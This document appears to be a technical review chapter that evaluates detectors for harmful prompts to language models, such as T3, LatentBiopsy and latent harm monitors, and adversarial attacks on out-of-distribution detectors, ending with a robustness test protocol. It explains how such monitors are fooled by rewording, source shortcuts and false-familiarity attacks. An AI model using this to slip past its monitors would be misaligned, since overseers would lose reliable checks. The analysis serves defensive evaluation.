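Filters for language models are usually classifiers trained on harmful requests, so a new kind of attack may get past them until someone collects examples of it. In February 2026, Ganguly and colleagues presented Trust The Typical (T3), a detector that learns only from safe prompts and flags any prompt that departs from them. T3 is therefore close to a conservative concept in practice.

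### From a prompt to twelve numbers

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three pretrained encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. T3 scales every embedding to length 1, so only its direction matters. T3 is named after the typical set, and the embeddings of 10,000 Alpaca prompts do lie in a thin shell around their mean.

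T3 doesn't fit a density to the embeddings themselves. It describes each new prompt by its neighbours, using a reference set of m safe prompts and the batch of n prompts under test. Around every reference prompt, it draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Each encoder then supplies four statistics:

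| Statistic | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if at least one reference prompt's ball contains the new prompt, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

Suppose k is 5 and the reference set and the batch each have 1,000 prompts. If the batch is entirely ordinary, a new prompt's ball contains five reference prompts on average, because reference prompts and batch prompts are equally likely to be close to it. Suppose instead that 300 prompts in the batch are insults from social media. Each insult has other insults nearby, so its ball is small and probably contains no reference prompts. If it contains none, its recall and coverage are zero.

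With three encoders, each prompt gets twelve numbers. T3 fits either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture (a density made of several Gaussians) to the numbers for safe prompts. A new prompt's score measures how unusual its twelve numbers are.

### Which error the percentages count

Under Ganguly and colleagues' reversed definition, FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags, but their reported figures do not fit this definition. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attack prompts, and they reported a rate of 4.35%. That equals 2 out of 46, whereas the closest possible rate with 250 safe prompts is 4.40%, or 11 out of 250. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, they used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones and reported 22.17% for one version of T3. That equals 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives the same rate.

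The calculations therefore appear to follow the usual OOD convention. If so, the figures measure false acceptance of harmful prompts, not the inconvenience to ordinary users that the paper discusses. The table uses this interpretation and gives the range across T3's two versions.

| Source of the harmful prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% |
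| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958–0.968 | 16–17% |
| OR-Bench | 0.911–0.934 | 22–25% |
| WildGuardMix, human-labelled part | 0.862–0.888 | 37–38% |
| HarmBench (varied harmful requests) | 0.758–0.810 | 59–67% |
| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 0.608–0.728 | 78–88% |
| XSTest (a test of over-refusal) | 0.580–0.679 | 81–88% |

On OffensEval, T3 did far better than any competitor, the best of which accepted 52% of the offensive posts, but it no longer led on the harder sets. A version of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 that gives graded scores accepted 36% of HarmBench, and DuoGuard, another classifier trained on harmful examples, reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest.

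The best figures also depend on the other prompts in the batch. In a separate comparison on four test sets, Ganguly and colleagues tested pairs of statistics. The rate was at most 4% with recall and coverage, which depend on the rest of the batch, but 21% to 35% with precision and density, which depend only on the reference set. A benchmark batch contains many harmful prompts from one collection, so they are close to one another. If an attacker sends one harmful request among ordinary ones, the request has no such close neighbours, so its ball is larger and may include some reference prompts. The results for precision and density alone may therefore be the better guide for a live service.

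### Harm, or only a different source

In most of these tests, the safe prompts come from collections of instructions and the harmful ones from other sources. An offensive social media post differs from an Alpaca instruction in length, spelling and purpose as well as offensiveness, so a harmless post about the weather might look just as unfamiliar. Measuring how many harmless posts from the same source T3 accepts would control for this, but Ganguly and colleagues do not report that for OffensEval.

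The results in other languages have the same problem. One version of T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, which the researchers take as evidence that harmful prompts have the same geometric signature in every language. A detector that flagged all prompts in unfamiliar languages could get similar results. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to test T3 on harmless prompts in Japanese or Polish.

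Two tests do take both groups from one source. The first uses HH-RLHF, a collection of paired responses in which people marked the one they preferred. The test treats the preferred responses as safe and the others as harmful. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5, which is chance. This test may be too hard, since the response people liked less need not be harmful. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the scores to the collection, whose "safe" half includes lists of profanities. Yet their appendix lists the same collection as one of four equal sources of T3's usual safe examples.

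OR-Bench is the fairer test, and T3 clearly detected something there besides the prompts' source. But T3 was trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, which were chosen because they tend to trigger needless refusals. The result therefore doesn't show how often a detector trained on ordinary instructions would reject such prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the 46 attack prompts mentioned above, which present harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 accepted two. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 can detect harmful requests that resemble safe ones, but all 46 prompts came from a single rewriting method, which may have given them a recognizable style. With so few prompts, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 15%.

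Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a difference in source can inflate results. Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. The study compared ordinary cross-validation, where each test set contains prompts from the same datasets as the training set, with leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on that.

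On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Some datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could infer the label by recognizing the dataset. But the problem also affected mixed datasets, where the weighted gap in accuracy was 12.5 points, excluding one dataset that was almost all malicious. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset up to 96.6% of the time, depending on how it encoded the activations.

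Fomin also checked which features kept their weight when a dataset was left out. If leaving out a collection of emails lowers a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.2, the feature was mostly detecting those emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this general kind, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close the gap. The classifiers relied partly on the source even though they had labels showing which differences mattered. A detector trained only on safe prompts has no such labels, so its training does even less to discourage reliance on the source.

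### One angle inside the model

The same doubt applies to a much simpler detector, LatentBiopsy, which Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built from only 200 safe prompts. It takes the activations at a prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) and finds the direction c in which the safe activations vary most. For a new prompt with activations f, it computes the angle

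θ = arccos(f · c / ‖f‖)

and fits a Gaussian to the angles of the safe prompts. The score rises as θ moves away from the safe average in either direction. The detector needs both directions, because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other.

Across six variants of two small models, the detector separated harmful prompts from ordinary safe ones with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964, and from XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words, with an AUROC of 1.000. It worked about as well on variants whose ability to refuse had been removed, so it was not just detecting a decision to refuse.

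However, every harmful prompt came from AdvBench, every ordinary one from Alpaca and every alarming but harmless one from XSTest. A perfect score against XSTest is less surprising if the detector can distinguish AdvBench's commands from XSTest's questions. The harmful prompts' angles had a spread of about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer attributes this tight cluster to harmful intent, but 520 short commands in one style might also cluster tightly. He also chose the layer of the network by its performance on the evaluation data, though nearby layers gave similar results.

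### Local sparsity

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, about 206,000 safe examples for each model. It records the activations at the end of the model's response, so its boundary encloses safe exchanges and not just safe requests. A sparse autoencoder then converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero. Typically, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, about 100 of which are active for any one input.

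Local sparsity means that similar safe inputs share most of their active features. Questions about French and Spanish verbs, for example, might use mostly the same hundred features, so a detector can compare them on those and ignore the thousands of others. In LLaMA3-8B, 22 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation in a typical cluster of similar inputs when only the cluster's most active features were used, compared with 72 when all features were used. Working in fewer dimensions reduces the problem that distances between points look alike in high dimensions.

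The researchers built two detectors on this idea. Both begin by sorting the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.

- FreqMask-KM keeps the features that are active most often across all safe examples. Its score is the sum of the absolute differences between a new input's features and those at the centre of the nearest cluster.
- LearnedMask-LoRA learns a separate selection of features and a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the error in reconstructing the new input's activations.

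They tested six models on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. These are the ranges across the models:

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught when 5% of safe ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.762–0.937 | 26–68% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.794–0.919 | 36–72% |
| Gaussian mixture on ordinary activations | 0.780–0.942 | 34–73% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.972–0.993 | 88–96% |

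Detection without unsafe examples is therefore possible, but even the best of these detectors misses more than a quarter of unsafe inputs at this setting. It is also unclear how much local sparsity helps, because an ordinary Gaussian mixture did about as well. When Chen and colleagues selected the most active features separately for each cluster, which should exploit local structure more directly, FreqMask-KM's average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. They see the similar results of their two main detectors as support for the general idea, regardless of the algorithm. Fomin's results are another reason for caution, because classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features transferred worse to new datasets than classifiers on ordinary activations (AUROC 0.838 against 0.912).

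The detector's task may also be easier if it reads activations from the end of the response. If a model refuses a harmful request, its final activations reflect the refusal, so a detector that recognizes refusals will appear to recognize harm. Such a detector would be least useful on the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Chen and colleagues ran the control that most of T3's tests lack. They added two kinds of harmless text absent from the safe examples: everyday sentence-completion problems and conversations with a helpful assistant. They kept the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe inputs and counted what FreqMask-KM flagged. They then repeated the test after calibrating the detector on 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data.

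| Model | Unsafe flagged, before | Unfamiliar harmless flagged, before | Unsafe flagged, after | Unfamiliar harmless flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.0% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 5.1% | 73.0% | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 13.7% | 15.5% | 91.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 83.2% | 97.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 29.5% | 12.3% | 77.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.4% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 2.6% |

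Before calibration, the detector flagged unfamiliar harmless text more often than unsafe text on five of the six models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 and was below chance on three models. This is strong evidence against treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, because the same score ranked both kinds of unfamiliar input. The detector caught fewer unsafe inputs here than in the main test, probably because this test pools all of them and the main test gives its three categories equal weight.

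The calibration replaces an input's score s with a<sub>c</sub>s + b<sub>c</sub>, where c is the nearest cluster. A single pair of numbers for all clusters would leave the ranking unchanged as long as a was positive. Separate pairs help because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless inputs fell into one to three others. The calibration can therefore raise scores in the first group of clusters and lower them in the second. If a cluster has too few labelled examples for a reliable estimate, its numbers stay close to those fitted to all the labelled data.

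After calibration, the AUROC was 0.962 to 0.986 for FreqMask-KM and 0.976 to 0.990 for LearnedMask-LoRA. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM still reached 0.730 to 0.892. This is useful for a builder who can label a small sample. But the calibrated detector has now learned from unsafe examples, and the harmless text used for calibration and testing came from the same two collections. Harmless text from a third unfamiliar collection might fall into a cluster that the calibration had marked as dangerous. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

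### Rewording the request

A request's wording can change while its intent stays the same. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used this to test 38 monitors, across 15 models, that are designed to detect harm from a model's activations. They rewrote harmful and harmless requests with new wording, persuasive framing and the kinds of wrapper that attackers use, and made some harmless requests sound alarming. The monitors were trained on harmful examples as well as safe ones, which gave them an advantage over T3.

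Some monitors use the activations at the end of the request, before the model starts to form a reply. One of them, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. In all 15 models, it ranked prompts by harmfulness less accurately than a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the text. More flexible monitors at the same position did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, so the activations seemed to add little information beyond the text.

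Monitors that read just before the reply did better. They caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. To see whether they were detecting harm or the model's plan to refuse, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let π<sub>AB</sub> be the AUROC with which model A's monitor identifies the requests that A refused and B answered, and π<sub>BA</sub> the same with the models swapped. They compute

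Π = π<sub>AB</sub> + π<sub>BA</sub> − 1

If both monitors give every request the same score, Π is zero, because any advantage in matching A's refusals is cancelled by an equal disadvantage in matching B's. A positive value shows that each monitor follows its own model's decisions. By this and other measures, the monitors at the end of the request were largely independent of refusals, but those just before the reply were not. A monitor that follows the model's decision is of little help once an attacker has got the model to comply. Part of the apparent gain from the monitors just before the reply also came from refusals in unusual words, which the automatic count had recorded as answers.

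Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Schwarz in which monitors' AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless requests were about the same topic. In other benchmarks, the topic often reveals the label, much as the dataset did in Fomin's.

### Unfamiliar as a stand-in for unsafe

So far, unfamiliarity has not been a reliable sign that a request is unsafe. It works as a coarse filter when harmful requests differ from safe ones in topic or style as well as in intent. It works much less well when harmful requests look ordinary, and T3 appears to accept most such requests in HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest. Any boundary based on the text alone will make some errors of this kind, because a worried parent and someone who means harm may use exactly the same words to ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous.

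A stricter threshold would let fewer harmful requests through, but Ganguly and colleagues do not report how many fewer. It would also reject more safe requests, and a public service that rejects 5% of them already turns away 50,000 out of every million. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen out unusual prompts and a slower reasoning model to judge the ones near the boundary. T3 added only 1.5% to 6% to generation time in a test with a very small language model. But the reasoning model would also need to examine requests well inside the boundary, because T3 may score a harmful request as entirely typical.

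The approach suits a narrow service much better. Nearly all the methods Ganguly and colleagues tried did extremely well when the accepted examples were mathematics problems and the outsiders were questions about philosophy, literature or cooking. A mathematics tutor can reject a cooking question as outside its purpose without deciding whether the question is dangerous. Its builder still has to check for harmful requests written as mathematics problems, and should test them alongside harmless problems from the same source.

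## Testing the boundary against adversarial inputs

A harmful request disguised as a mathematics problem is an adversarial input, which is an input that someone has altered or searched for so that the detector misjudges it. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections used outsiders that were not tailored to the detector. Balachandran's stress test was an exception, but it moved the features directly, whereas an attacker has to change the input itself.

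### Two attacks on a detector

An attack adds a change δ to an input x. If ε is the largest change allowed, there are two ways to cause an error:

- Make an outsider look familiar, by finding δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and u(x + δ) ≤ t.
- Make an insider look strange, by finding δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and u(x + δ) > t.

An attacker can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, or a familiar one look unfamiliar. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* calls these false familiarity and false novelty. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, illustrate them with a self-driving car that slows down when its camera sees something unusual, such as fog. An attacker could make the fog look like a clear road, so that the car doesn't slow down, or make a clear road look unusual, so that it slows down unnecessarily.

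False familiarity attacks, which make novel inputs look familiar, defeat a conservative concept by causing false acceptances. False novelty attacks are dangerous only if they cause so many false rejections that operators loosen the threshold.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about how much the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. The usual limit for small photographs is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can hardly see such a change, so an altered photograph of a chisel still looks like a chisel.

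Many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in the score u. Suppose u is a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each value is randomly raised or lowered by 8/255, the changes mostly cancel and u typically shifts by about 0.017. If an attacker chooses each change to lower u, it falls by 0.96, about 55 times as much. A detector can therefore be very stable under random noise and still fail under attack.

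*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector was trained but has no access to it, and so trains a substitute and attacks that, because inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

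Even a perfect-knowledge attack tests very little of the input space if its perturbation budget is small. About 10<sup>3,780</sup> images lie within 8/255 of a given photograph, but that is only one in 10<sup>3,618</sup> of all the images in the CIFAR-10 format. The test covers only images close to the out-of-distribution images that somebody collected, whereas an optimizer, covered in the next section, can start from any image and change it by any amount. Passing the bounded test is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a boundary that fails it will almost certainly fail against an optimizer too.

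### Ten detectors and one well-chosen objective

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, all meant to recognize photographs that an attacker had altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. Some used a second network, while others looked for statistical traces of the alteration or compared the classifier's answers before and after blurring the image. The attack solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

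where x′ is the altered image, ℓ is low when x′ gets the label that the attacker wants, and c balances the two aims. To attack a detector as well, the attacker designs ℓ so that it is low only if x′ also passes the detector.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detectors, five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on simple data sets.

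One of the detectors was an extra category for altered images, added to the network much like the "other" category in an earlier section. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner took the extra category into account, their attack succeeded every time, and the category raised the average change needed to fool the network only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, catching 70% of altered images meant flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

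Their most useful finding for a builder is that the obvious choice of objective ℓ often made a detector seem far more robust than it was, because the search got stuck. A failed attack may therefore reflect a badly chosen objective.

Sehwag and colleagues showed in 2019 that attackers can alter out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to get them past OOD detectors. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks on both in-distribution and OOD inputs greatly reduced detection accuracy. They proposed a defence called ATD, which trains a network to distinguish the two kinds of input using features from a classifier already hardened against attacks.

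*HALO* reports that an undefended detector, trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary outlier exposure, had an average AUROC of 0.966 across six out-of-distribution datasets. An attack on the out-of-distribution inputs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced the average to 0.010.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Hein and colleagues tried an early version for OOD detection that attacked only the outliers. ATOM, a later method of this kind, had an average AUROC of 0.646 when Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked the OOD inputs, but only 0.095 when they attacked the in-distribution inputs.

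In a small artificial problem, two squares in a plane contain in-distribution points from two classes, and two more squares contain outliers. A boundary exists that is robust to every permitted perturbation, but only the network trained against attacks on both groups found one. Networks trained against attacks on only one group remained vulnerable to attacks on the other.

Their method, HALO, therefore attacks both groups. Leaving out one term, it minimizes the sum of two losses, with a weight on the second:

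- For insiders, CE(f(x), y) + β max<sub>δ</sub> KL(f(x), f(x + δ))
- For outliers, KL(f(x′), uniform) + β max<sub>δ</sub> KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first part of each loss comes from ordinary outlier exposure. The second part finds the change that most alters the network's output and trains the network to resist it. A larger β makes the network more robust to the heaviest attacks but lowers performance on unaltered images. The omitted term reduces this drop in performance by discouraging the network from resisting changes much larger than the budget.

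The results suggest that attacks on outliers are not enough for building a conservative concept. HALO's average AUROC under attacks on outliers was 0.796, compared with 0.646 for ATOM, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Smoothing the score

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses smoothing, which needs no retraining. The method makes 25 noisy copies of each input, scores all of them with an existing detector, and takes the median, so an attacker has to shift the scores of most of the copies.

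Their method, ROSS, also uses the spread of the 25 scores, because outsiders' scores tend to vary more under noise. In their convention a high score means familiar. If m is the median, s is the level that 95% of insiders exceed, and d is the typical distance of the scores from their median, then

familiarity = min(s, m) + max(0, m − s) · (1 + λ/d)

The method gives a stability bonus only to inputs that already look familiar, meaning those that score above s. Otherwise, it would also raise the scores of out-of-distribution inputs whose scores are low but very steady. With λ = 0.05, a spread of 0.05 doubles the part of the score above s, while a spread of 0.5 increases it by only 10%.

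The detector's performance depends heavily on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.025, the AUROC was 0.912 on unaltered images but 0.189 when outsiders were attacked at 8/255. With 0.25, the figures were 0.588 and 0.505, so the detector was hardly useful even without an attacker. Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise.

With that setting, the results at three budgets were:

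| Budget | Original score, outsiders attacked | ROSS, outsiders attacked | ROSS, insiders attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.569 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| 4/255 | 0.241 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| 8/255 | 0.035 | 0.543 | 0.569 |

ROSS performs much better than the original score, but at the largest attack budget it is barely better than chance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of insiders, it accepted 46% of unaltered outsiders and 88% of attacked ones.

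Even these figures may be too favourable, because the main attacks targeted the original score and ignored the smoothing and the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS itself, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and found it weaker than the attack that ignored the defence. They take this as support for their main test, but it may only mean that their search was not good enough. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the simpler attack, so a properly optimized attack on ROSS should do at least as well.

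### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, so it replaces the search for one. One method is to compute the range of values each unit in the network can take. If every input to a unit can change by at most ε, the unit's weighted sum can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for every logit, and therefore an upper limit on the network's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to train networks whose confidence provably stays low around outliers.

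Suppose an altered awl can have a screwdriver logit of at most 1 and a chisel logit of at least 0. The screwdriver logit then exceeds the chisel logit by at most 1, so the confidence that the awl is a screwdriver is at most 73%. If the builder accepts a tool as a screwdriver only when the confidence is above 90%, no permitted change can get this awl accepted. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the calculation assumes that every unit can reach its worst value at once, so a limit of 95% would not prove that an attack exists.

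Smoothing can also certify a limit on the score. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a change to the input of Euclidean length r can raise the median score no higher than the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores for noisy copies of the original input, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = σ, the limit is the 84th percentile. Chiang and colleagues used this result in 2020 to certify object detectors.

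ROSS has no certificate, and this result wouldn't give it a useful one. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives r = 1.74. If ROSS's noise of 0.1 is on the same scale, that is more than 17 standard deviations, so the limit is effectively the highest score any noisy copy could get. If the attacker changes every value equally, r stays below 0.1 only when each change is less than half a colour step.

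Each kind of certificate covers something different:

| Certificate | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit around an outlier | No change within ε raises this outlier's confidence above the limit | Outsiders that nobody checked; larger changes; insiders made to look strange |
| Limit on a smoothed score | The median stays between two percentiles of the original scores | Changes that are large compared with the noise |
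| Proof that a classifier's label is constant near the input | The classifier gives no other label within the stated distance | Whether that label is right; outsiders, for which no label is right |

A proven limit on a classifier's confidence around outliers comes closest to what a conservative concept needs. But the proof applies only around the particular outliers it was computed for, and doesn't extend to a new kind of tool.

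### Clean and attacked results together

The table gives average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first four rows come from *HALO*, and ROSS used the same six out-of-distribution datasets.

| Method | No attack | Outsiders attacked | Insiders attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
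| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.646 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.723 | 0.661 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.618 |
| ROSS | 0.847 | 0.543 | 0.569 | not reported |
| SaGD | 0.958 | not reported | not reported | 0.947 |

HALO performs worse than its average on out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the in-distribution data. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, its AUROC was 0.834 without an attack and 0.675 when those inputs were attacked. HALO also has trouble when the in-distribution data is more varied. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.5 when both sets were attacked.

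SaGD, in the last row, seems to have almost solved the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) describes the method, which trains on attacked insiders without outliers, steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights don't matter much, and uses the nearest-neighbour distance as the score. The attack in the table lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, the AUROC was 0.930.

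There are reasons to doubt these figures. With CIFAR-100 as the insiders, four of the five main attacks made detection better, with one raising the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.881. An attack aimed at the detector should never do this, because it can always leave the input unchanged. The paper describes standard attacks from a toolbox and doesn't say that they targeted the unfamiliarity score. An attack that aims to change a classifier's label may leave an outsider looking as unfamiliar as before.

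The effect is clearer in one of the paper's own variants, whose AUROC rose from 0.603 on unaltered images to 0.952 under a simple one-step attack. The attack evidently made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Both papers also tested ATD. In *HALO*, a version trained with extra data fell from 0.912 to 0.591 when both groups were under attack. In Li, Chang and Chen's tests, ATD fell only from 0.942 to 0.796 at the same attack budget. The outsiders and the training differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that Li, Chang and Chen used weaker attacks. Until someone attacks SaGD's distance score directly, a builder shouldn't treat 0.947 as a measure of its robustness.

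### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier. A detector is robust at distance ε for an insider x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

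The classifier first runs the detector on an altered input x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x, the search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is then at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector can't have mislabeled it.

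Suppose a detector labels a 100 mm screwdriver correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels any version of it from 80 to 120 mm long, so ε is 20 mm. Someone lengthens the screwdriver to 110 mm, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches lengths from 100 to 120 mm, finds one the detector accepts, and answers "screwdriver".

The search is trivial with one measurement, but for a neural network it requires solving an optimization problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably, so the construction is not a practical classifier. However, it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this makes the result informative, because evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. That argument is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

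The reverse also holds. If a classifier is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Doing so lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. An approximate version is practical when one can certify that the label is constant nearby.

The factor of two provides a check on published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier without extra data had reached about 79%. He checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known, although none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later attacks had already broken many of them. Results for certified detectors, by contrast, closely matched the factor-of-two prediction.

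The theorem is about altered insiders with known labels, but much the same argument works for a conservative concept. Suppose a boundary accepts unaltered insiders and rejects all outsiders altered by up to ε, but may also reject altered insiders. A new rule accepts an input if the old boundary accepts anything within ε/2 of it. This rule accepts insiders altered by up to ε/2, because the original insider is in range. It rejects outsiders altered by up to ε/2, because everything in range is within ε of the original outsider. Under attacks of up to ε/2, the new rule therefore rejects insiders no more often than the old boundary rejects unaltered ones, and accepts outsiders no more often than the old boundary does under attacks of up to ε.

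A builder who stops trying to classify altered insiders correctly can thus at most double the perturbation budget, leaving aside the computation the search requires. A robust boundary may still be possible, but a claim that one withstands attacks on near outsiders at 8/255 deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify both groups correctly at 4/255.

### A test protocol

1. Write down the budgets in the units of the measurements. An altered outsider must still be an outsider, so a 5 mm change is too large for a 55 mm miniature, which would become a legitimate 60 mm screwdriver.
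2. Set the threshold on unaltered, held-out insiders and freeze it.
3. Give the attacker full knowledge. The attack should target the number that the detector finally compares with the threshold, including any smoothing or extra checks, and start from the near outsiders in the specification.
4. Add an attack that ignores the defence, one transferred from a substitute network, and one that doesn't use gradients. Count an outsider as accepted if any of them succeeds, or if it passes unaltered.
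5. Repeat at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for images. Add one large enough to turn any outsider into an accepted example, purely to check the attack.
6. Run the same tests on insiders, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately, next to the rates without an attack.

The rule in step 4 matters because a real attacker uses whichever attack works. If three attacks each get a different 20% of outsiders accepted, the false-acceptance rate is 60%, although the average across attacks is 20%. Li, Chang and Chen's headline average even includes the condition without an attack.

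Some results show that an evaluation was too weak:

- Detection improves under attack, as it did in some of SaGD's tests.
- An attack designed for the defence does worse than one that ignores it, as with ROSS.
- Attacks without gradients, or transferred ones, beat the direct attack. This suggests that the defence hides useful gradients without removing the weakness. HALO passed this check on the data sets tested.
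- The success rate is still rising when the attack runs out of steps. HALO's AUROC under attacks on outsiders levelled off, at 0.796 after 40 steps and after 120.
- The attack fails at the enormous budget in step 5, where success should be easy.
- The detector implies a classifier much better than any that people have managed to build.

Even a strong attack gives only a lower limit on the share of tested outsiders that can get through, since a better attack might find more, while certificates give an upper limit. If attacks succeed on 12% of the outsiders and certificates rule out success on 55%, the true share within the budget is between 12% and 45%.

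## Using the boundary to limit an optimizer

The screwdriver machine can propose any design, unlike an attacker who can make only small changes to a known outsider, and it may compare thousands of designs before choosing one. Even if a builder knows the boundary's false-acceptance rate exactly, that rate doesn't give the chance that the chosen design is bad.

### What a search does to an error rate

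Suppose a boundary lets through one unacceptable design in 10,000. If a search tries N independent unacceptable designs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9999<sup>N</sup>:

| Unacceptable designs tried | Expected number accepted | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

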